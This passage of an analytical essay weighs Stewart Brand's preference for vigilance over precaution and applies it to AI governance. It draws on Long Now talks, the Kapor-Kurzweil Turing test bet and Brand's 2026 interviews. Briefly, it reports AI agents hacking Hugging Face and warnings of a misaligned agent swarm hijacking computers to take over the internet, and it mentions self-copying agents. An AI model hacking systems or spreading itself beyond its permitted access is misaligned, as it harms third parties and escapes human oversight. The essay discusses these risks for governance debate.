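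Governments can move quickly when they want to. McIntosh, in *With AI models and use outpacing governance, committees need help*, describes how the AI company Anthropic released a model called Fable on a Tuesday in June 2026, and by Friday the US government had suspended foreign nationals' access to it on national security grounds, which forced the company to take it offline. Long Now's *Pace Layers framework* allows for governance that is "innovative or responsive" but warns that sudden changes are probably a mistake. It gives no way to tell whether the suspension was responsive governance or a mistake. McIntosh's smaller and more usable idea is to give the people responsible for governing AI regular intelligence about it instead of having them rely on an annual survey.

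In his essay, Brand comes closest to describing a method for slowing something down when he discusses historic preservation. In the mid-20th century, groups such as Britain's National Trust persuaded people that clothes and tenants could change quickly but old buildings shouldn't. They slowed demolition and left the rest of the economy alone.

A 2026 campaign to "pace" AI takes a similar approach. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement* identifies three implicit claims in the campaign's open letter, which OpenAI and Anthropic both supported: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be seriously risky, and that building the option to slow it down is a good response. Supporters distinguish pacing from a pause. Zvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes Daniel Eth, who compares a pause to stepping on a car's brakes and pacing to not attaching a rocket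 engine that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour.

### Precaution and vigilance

Brand objects to the precautionary principle, a much broader way of slowing technology that would hold back a new technology while serious harm from it can't be ruled out. In *Whole Earth Discipline* (2009), he argued that the principle leaves out the harm of going without the technology. He preferred vigilance, which means letting people try the technology, monitoring it closely and adjusting the rules as evidence comes in.

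Brand supported nuclear power because he thought climate change was a greater danger than reactors and their waste. He supported genetically engineered crops because he thought the environmental movement's opposition had done real harm, especially in poor countries. He later took up de-extinction through Revive & Restore, where, according to his website, he works to apply biotechnology to reviving species and to "genetic rescue".

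Vigilance works only where people can see an error and undo it. Brand's cases meet these conditions fairly well. An operator can shut down a reactor but cannot undo a meltdown, and a farmer can stop planting a crop, but its genes may already have spread to wild relatives. AI systems vary more in how well they meet the conditions. Anthropic could take Fable offline within days because it ran the model on computers it controlled, but no developer can withdraw a model whose weights have been published.

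The clearest recent test came when OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used the incident to argue for slowing down. Downes (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, quotes his warning that a more capable swarm of agents, just as misaligned, "could have caused catastrophic damage". Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might take over the entire internet with a hard-to-remove network of hijacked computers.

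Brand could cite the same incident in favour of vigilance, since the failure was survivable, people noticed it, and it started a debate about safeguards. Amodei would reply that vigilance works only while failures stay small, and that capabilities are growing so quickly that the next failure may be large.

AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* collects several arguments that slowing down would make things worse: faster work now might make progress smoother, safety research may go better just before the dangerous systems arrive, and a slowdown today might lead to a rush later. Downes doubts that Amodei's measures match the risk, and points to Anthropic's statement that a pause by one laboratory would only change who was in front.

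Those objections bear on whether a slowdown would work. They don't show that vigilance is enough when the first serious error is permanent. Brand's approach seems right for an AI service that its operator can watch and switch off. It's much weaker for published model weights, or for agents that can copy themselves to other people's computers, where the case for checks before release is strong.

### Keeping things going

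In 2024 Brand wrote that a civilisation's continuity depends partly on exploration, but that "most of the work is maintenance". His book *Maintenance: Of Everything, Part One* (2026) opens with the 1968 Golden Globe, a solo sailing race around the world. Nine men started and only Robin Knox-Johnston, a brilliant improviser, finished. Brand told Carroll that when Knox-Johnston had to set a tiny gap in his charger without a gauge, he worked out how many pages of his logbook made an inch and used a few as a measure. His rival Bernard Moitessier, who dropped out near the end because he was enjoying himself too much to stop sailing, had kept his boat so simple that he could fix whatever broke.

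Brand finds the same contrast in two cars that he dates to 1908. Rolls-Royce's workers filed every part to fit the parts around it. The car was extremely reliable, but the owner had to send it back to the company for any upkeep. Henry Ford built the Model T from interchangeable parts for a country of dirt roads, so owners could repair it themselves, and other firms sold kits to turn it into something else. Brand clearly prefers the Ford, but he doesn't think easy repair is the only thing that matters. He told Carroll that scientific and engineering progress keeps producing things that need less maintenance, and that people lose repair skills as a result.

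A machine can go wrong in many more ways than it can go right, and the people who fix it see most of the failures. Brand concludes that skilled maintainers come to know more about a system than its designers do, and that products improve when the makers listen to them. Early personal computer companies paid close attention to user groups, whose members showed them faults and workarounds. Xerox mismanaged the technicians who repaired its copiers, and Brand thinks this contributed to its downfall.

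He added that such learning is harder with software, because it keeps changing. If a laboratory releases four models in seven weeks, users have about twelve days to learn how each one fails before the next arrives.

Manufacturers can also prevent owners from maintaining what they buy. Farmers used to revere the tractor maker John Deere, but turned against it when it made them go through its dealers for repairs. Brand argues that people who can't fix a thing don't really own it. On The Ezra Klein Show, he agreed that governments should make companies allow repairs, and pointed to laws in Massachusetts and Colorado. He thinks competition will persuade some companies, but that governments need to step in where a firm has too much control over its market. Such laws are an example of vigilance working as he intended, because the harm is obvious and a legislature can correct it.

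McDowell-Sweet and Travers (2026) admire the book, with reservations, in *Maintaining Everything That Matters*. Travers repeats another reviewer's complaint that the examples are mostly war and fast cars, although women do much of the work of maintaining civilisation. McDowell-Sweet, who has worked in manufacturing, calls the book a manifesto rather than a playbook and wishes it included the scale that industry uses for maintenance. At the lowest level, people fix things when they break. At the next levels, they service them on a schedule, then according to use, then when a sensor passes a preset threshold. At the highest level, they predict failures from continuous monitoring. Brand's vigilance could mean almost any of these, and for AI it matters a great deal whether someone has chosen the threshold in advance.

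Brand is more cautious about repairs than about new technology. He told Carroll that a repair is a trauma for the thing being repaired, and that a person who doesn't completely understand the problem should stop and ponder. After a collision with a ship bent the bowsprit, the spar at the front of his boat, Moitessier made himself think for two days before touching it. Brand admitted on The Ezra Klein Show that he is an optimist, which he called "fatal for maintenance". When he hears an odd noise, he thinks it probably isn't serious, while a good maintainer assumes it is.

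## What Brand and his Long Now speakers have said about AI

Vernor Vinge spoke at the Long Now Foundation in February 2007, as part of the talks on long-term thinking that Brand had started in 2003, although Vinge thought AI would probably make such thinking useless. Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, argued that events after the Singularity, once minds that surpass humans have arrived, are "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm", and that long-term thinking is therefore "almost by definition" impractical in such a future.

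His argument counts against detailed plans, such as a schedule for repairing a clock in the year 7000, but it doesn't show that an organisation building a 10,000-year clock was wasting its time. People can affect a future they can't foresee, and those who decide how the first superhuman minds work may affect it more than anyone before them. Longtermists start from much the same premise and conclude that the far future deserves more attention.

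Vinge got around the problem as a scenario planner would, by asking how the Singularity might fail to happen. He still considered it the most likely non-catastrophic future, but if it never happened, plans reaching more than fifty years ahead could matter a great deal.

### Three futures without a Singularity

Vinge thought software was the most likely obstacle to strong AI. Hardware kept improving, but enormous software projects at the FBI and the IRS failed. If that continued, nobody could use faster chips, so manufacturers would stop rushing to make them, materials research would stagnate, and strong AI would never arrive. He called this scenario the Age of Failed Dreams and pictured elderly nerds in 2040 wandering around their retirement homes, asking where the Singularity was.

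Engineers have since overcome that obstacle by training software on huge amounts of data instead of writing it all by hand. The three futures Vinge described next could still come about in other ways.

In the first, environmental stress pushes countries back into nuclear confrontation, and one "bad afternoon" ends civilisation. Vinge thought people had forgotten how dangerous the years between 1970 and 1990 were, when governments might have fired tens of thousands of warheads within days. In the second, a golden age, the population settles at about three billion, education spreads, and people stay young for centuries, which gives them a personal stake in the distant future. In the third, which he found more plausible than the golden age, civilisation falls and recovers repeatedly. Its most enduring heroes are archaeologists and "software dumpster divers" who dig up lost programs.

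Vinge's main worry about all three was that humanity has only one history to learn from. Researchers can discover the risks of a diet by following thousands of people, because one person's life doesn't provide enough evidence. He wanted self-sufficient settlements in space because they would give people many histories to compare and a better chance of surviving. He argued that the first step was to make launches at least ten times cheaper.

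Vinge wasn't convinced that AIs would exterminate humanity. According to the foundation's summary of his talk, he expected them to be wise enough to keep people as a backup, because human minds can work without massive connectivity. When Brand asked how long AIs would be smart enough to exterminate people but not yet wise enough to keep them around, Vinge said "about four hours."

The joke assumes that wisdom follows intelligence almost at once and that a wise AI would still need a backup. An AI that could build its own spare computers might not need human backups.

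### Sterling's reply, and Brand's

Bruce Sterling had attacked the idea of the Singularity from the same stage three years earlier. In *The Singularity*, Sterling (2004) called it an end-of-history notion that was already showing its age. He said computer networks had accelerated wildly but water networks hadn't. He also thought believers in the Singularity had never defined "intelligence", and that anyone who leaves a term undefined can easily divide by zero and get infinite speed. The idea reminded him of the dot-com bubble because it had no business model.

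That last jibe is dated now that companies sell machine intelligence by subscription. His point about water remains more convincing, because pipes and reservoirs still take years to build, however fast software improves.

Sterling then supposed that a Singularity did happen. He said the people living after it wouldn't feel "post" anything, and most of their lives would seem banal to them. There would be several Singularities on different schedules, with more to follow. This answers Vinge better than the mockery does, because a messy series of changes leaves plenty for long-term thinkers to do.

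He was less relaxed about AI than his jokes suggest. "Human cognition becoming industrialized is something I actually worry about," he said, and he described some ways to stop a runaway technology. Scientists could award a Nobel Prize for restraint, which is the weakest of these options but the only one anybody would choose. Commerce could turn scientists into mercenaries, which would destroy the prestige of dangerous research but not the danger. Or a new technology could level a few cities, after which a world government would hunt down anyone working on it.

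Brand's position in *The Clock of the Long Now* (1999) was closer to Sterling's than to Vinge's. In his account of pace layers, the slower parts of a civilisation can usually absorb the shock of rapid technological change. This doesn't fully answer Vinge's point, because creatures who surpass people at everything would also surpass them at governing and making culture, the slow layers Brand was relying on.

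The foundation's recent programme has moved from whether superhuman minds will arrive to how people might live with them. For October 2026 it announced a conversation between the writer Baratunde Thurston and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who leads a research group at Google. According to the announcement, *On Interdependence* (Thurston and Agüera y Arcas, 2026), Thurston presents interdependence as an Indigenous principle that holds for all living systems, and Agüera y Arcas argues for "AI symbiosis". Agüera y Arcas holds that life doesn't tend to thrive through hierarchies of dominance, that explosions of intelligence have their roots in groups, and that people are already part of what they create.

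This picture is more hopeful than Vinge's, but it has the same weakness. Cooperation in nature usually lasts only while each partner has something the other needs, and people may not always have something that AIs need. Symbiosis, as biologists use the word, also includes parasitism, in which one partner benefits at the other's expense.

### A $20,000 bet on the Turing test

Brand and Kevin Kelly, a writer and co-founder of Long Now, set up Long Bets to hold people accountable for their predictions. Two people who disagree about something important publish their arguments and put up money, and the stakes go to the winner's chosen charity. In *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern compared the bets on offer with investing the same money in a stock index fund. He found the site dysfunctional as a prediction market and a poor way to raise money for charity.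 The site does still leave a public record of who was wrong and why.

The first bet was about AI. In *Bet 1*, Kapor and Kurzweil (2002) staked $20,000 on whether a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. Mitchell Kapor, a software entrepreneur, says none will, and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, says one will. The money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to Kurzweil's own foundation if Kurzweil wins.

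Kapor argued that most of what people know comes from having a body, feelings and a life in the world, and that they never write most of it down. A machine that learned by reading would therefore miss it, and a clever judge would find the gaps. Kurzweil relied on exponential growth. He estimated that a human brain performs 20 million billion operations a second, by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 operations a second, and he expected ordinary silicon chips to reach that speed before 2020. He expected the software to come from reverse engineering the brain, with the help of scanners the size of blood cells, and said that once a machine had basic language, it could read everything.

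Both men seem to have been wrong about how machines would become fluent. Nobody had to reverse engineer the brain. The machines learned mostly by reading, which Kapor thought would fail, and people turn out to have written a great deal about what it is like to be human. Kapor could still be right that two hours of hard questioning would expose what the machines lack.

*A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), which Kurzweil wrote in consultation with Kapor, sets out the rules. A committee of three runs the test, with one member for each side and a third who takes a middle position. The committee chooses three judges and three human "foils", whom the judges must not know even by reputation. Each judge chats by text with the computer and with each foil for two hours, so a trial takes eight hours per judge and 24 hours in total. A session needs at least three trials. Everyone may lie about their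 life history.

After the interviews the computer has to pass two tests:

- At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human.
- Each judge ranks the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer's median rank must equal or beat the median ranks of at least two of the three foils.

If two judges give the computer a 3 and the third gives it a 1, its median is 3. If the foils' medians are 2, 2 and 4, the computer has beaten two of them and passes the ranking test. It always passes that test if two judges put it in the top half. A perfect imitation could still fail. If the judges couldn't tell the candidates apart and ranked them at random, the computer would pass the ranking test nine times out of sixteen.

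A chatbot that fools strangers for five minutes hasn't won the bet for Kurzweil. In 2014 the organisers of one such contest declared that a program called Eugene Goostman had passed. Kurzweil wasn't impressed, though he stood to gain from a pass. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he expected a long period of dubious claims before a real pass. Researchers have since reported passes by large language models, but in chats far shorter than two hours. Longer conversations give the judges time to catch contradictions, and a committee with a member from each side would choose judges who know what to ask.

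The bet is still open. Kurzweil can call for a session before 2029 if he pays for it or raises the money. Otherwise, the last session takes place that year. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the 525 people who have answered the question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020) put the chance of a pass at 85%.

In 2022, Kelly offered to host a second AI bet next to it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of AI hype, had challenged Elon Musk to bet on how soon machines would match people's general intelligence, and other experts had raised the pool to $500,000. Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) reported that Musk hadn't replied. One task in the challenge was to turn proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose into a form that a computer can check, which AI systems have since done for some very long proofs. Specific tasks like this one may be a better basis for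 a bet than the Turing test, because people can see which ones a machine has done without first agreeing on what counts as human.

### Arguing with robots

Brand himself hasn't bet on any of this. Most of his comments about AI in 2026 came from interviews about his book on maintenance, and they start from his use of the tools. In January he told Carroll that he had been predicting for years that people would spend most of their time "arguing with robots". He said a robot works from an assumption about the situation, and if your situation is slightly different, you have to persuade it that it has answered a question you didn't ask. He finds this maddening but instructive. He also said that AIs are mostly "incredibly useful", and that when one isn't, you can try another or find a person.

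A month later, on EconTalk (2026), he said that he uses Google's Gemini for research and that it finds sources he would never have found himself. He hoped AI would take over what software engineers call toil, the endless work of keeping programs running as everything around them changes. He also expected AI to spread, like the Model T and the personal computer, to people who would adapt it to their own purposes.

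The host, the economist Russ Roberts, wondered whether people would lose the habit of vigilance once machines watched everything for them. Brand replied that it was "thermostats all the way down", and that people had relied on self-correcting devices since the governors on steam engines. The comparison is strange coming from Brand, because his complaint about AIs was that you have to guess what they are assuming. A thermostat responds to one number, and its owner can see the setting.

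By April, on The Ezra Klein Show, he was describing AIs as new species. He said that two people in conversation each have a fair idea of what the other is thinking, but an AI uses human language from a different frame, and each AI is different. He thinks getting to know something not quite human will teach people more about being human.

### The Catalog at OpenAI

Klein then asked Brand about the difficulty of understanding AI. Brand's book quotes the philosopher Matthew Crawford on the need for the things we use to be intelligible. Klein said he had first seen a physical copy of the *Whole Earth Catalog* at OpenAI's offices, in 2021 or 2022. He found this almost ironic, because the Catalog had tried to make the world understandable, while people at OpenAI were telling him that they didn't understand how their own systems worked at the core.

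Brand replied that large language models are intelligible as human intelligence in the sense that they were trained on human communication, but that what happens inside them in detail is much less intelligible. He expected them to move beyond human thought fairly soon, and compared people to redwoods trying to communicate with a hummingbird. At these levels, he said, we can engineer more than we can understand, so society needs specialists who study the systems in depth and can tell everyone else what they are fairly sure is going on.

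The first part of that reply confuses two kinds of understanding. A Model T owner could open the engine and find out why it had stopped. Someone who asks a language model why it made a mistake gets a fluent explanation that may have nothing to do with what happened inside the model. If AIs move beyond human thought, even their resemblance to us will do less to help us understand them.

Klein tried again, saying that somebody had at least known what every bolt in a Rolls-Royce did, whereas even the people making AI don't understand it. Brand answered that most things work pretty well most of the time, and moved on to how good YouTube is for repairs. His answer is true of refrigerators, but it doesn't address Klein's point about AI.

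Brand's specialists do exist in AI, where interpretability researchers try to work out what a model's internal activity means. But if Klein is right that even the people who build these systems don't understand them, the specialists can tell the rest of us much less than a mechanic could tell the owner of a Model T.

Later in the interview, Brand read out a passage by the philosopher Albert Borgmann about a horse that nuzzles its owner's chest. In his book, Brand follows the passage with the hope that a vehicle that "can care back" might come again someday. In the interview, he said that people may ask AIs for things that care back in some sense. He immediately asked whether they would be pretending or would mean it, and suggested that designers might make them mean it. Nobody knows how to check whether they do. Even Kurzweil, who expects people to treat a machine that passes the Turing test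 as conscious, wrote in 2002 that no objective test for subjective experience is free of philosophical assumptions.

### Real faults and imaginary ones

On EconTalk, Roberts asked Brand whether AI filled him with hope or fear. Brand gave his fullest answer that year, saying that AI is here to stay, like the personal computer and the internet. He said it would fail in small ways, which is how researchers learn, and in big ways, which is how societies decide to manage it. He said it would also fail globally, because countries will use it differently and some will be more military than others. He expected scary things to happen, as they had with poison gas, machine guns and nuclear weapons, but said that "one figures out a way".

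Brand took this reasoning from the physicist David Deutsch, who holds that people solve problems by finding better explanations and that each solution brings new problems. Brand said that when a technology is new, some people always imagine how it might go wrong. He said their ideas can be very creative but are irrelevant, because something else goes wrong instead. In his view, people should embrace the technology, get comfortable and then uncomfortable with it, and correct the mistakes that occur.

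Nuclear weapons are a poor example for this. Nobody could have learned to manage a full nuclear war by having one, and the people who planned against it had to imagine it. Vinge had made nearly the same point in his Long Now talk when he warned that humanity has only one history to learn from.

Brand's examples from sailing don't support his advice on AI either. Earlier in the same interview, he summed up three competitors in the Golden Globe race by their attitudes to trouble. Robin Knox-Johnston dealt with whatever came. Donald Crowhurst hoped for the best, and it killed him. Bernard Moitessier prepared for the worst, and Brand thought this freed him, because he could sail through a storm without worrying about his gear. Brand's advice on AI is to deal with whatever comes, as Knox-Johnston did. That worked for a superb improviser in a small boat he knew very well, but nobody at OpenAI told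 Klein that they understood their systems that well.

In the interviews with Carroll, Roberts and Klein, Brand gives no view on whether AI could cause human extinction, on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), on regulating AI, or on a pause. His interviewers hardly pressed him, and Roberts set aside the fear that an AI might turn everyone into paperclips. Metacast's *Why Everything Falls Apart* (2026) lists AI, bicycles, electric vehicles and nuclear power as topics of Michael Shermer's interview with Brand in May. Brand came closest to a view on extinction in his 2024 essay, where he put AI among the serious worries that people exaggerate into the certain end of civilisation. On regulation, he told Klein that governments should make manufacturers allow repairs, but neither asked what such a law would mean for AI.
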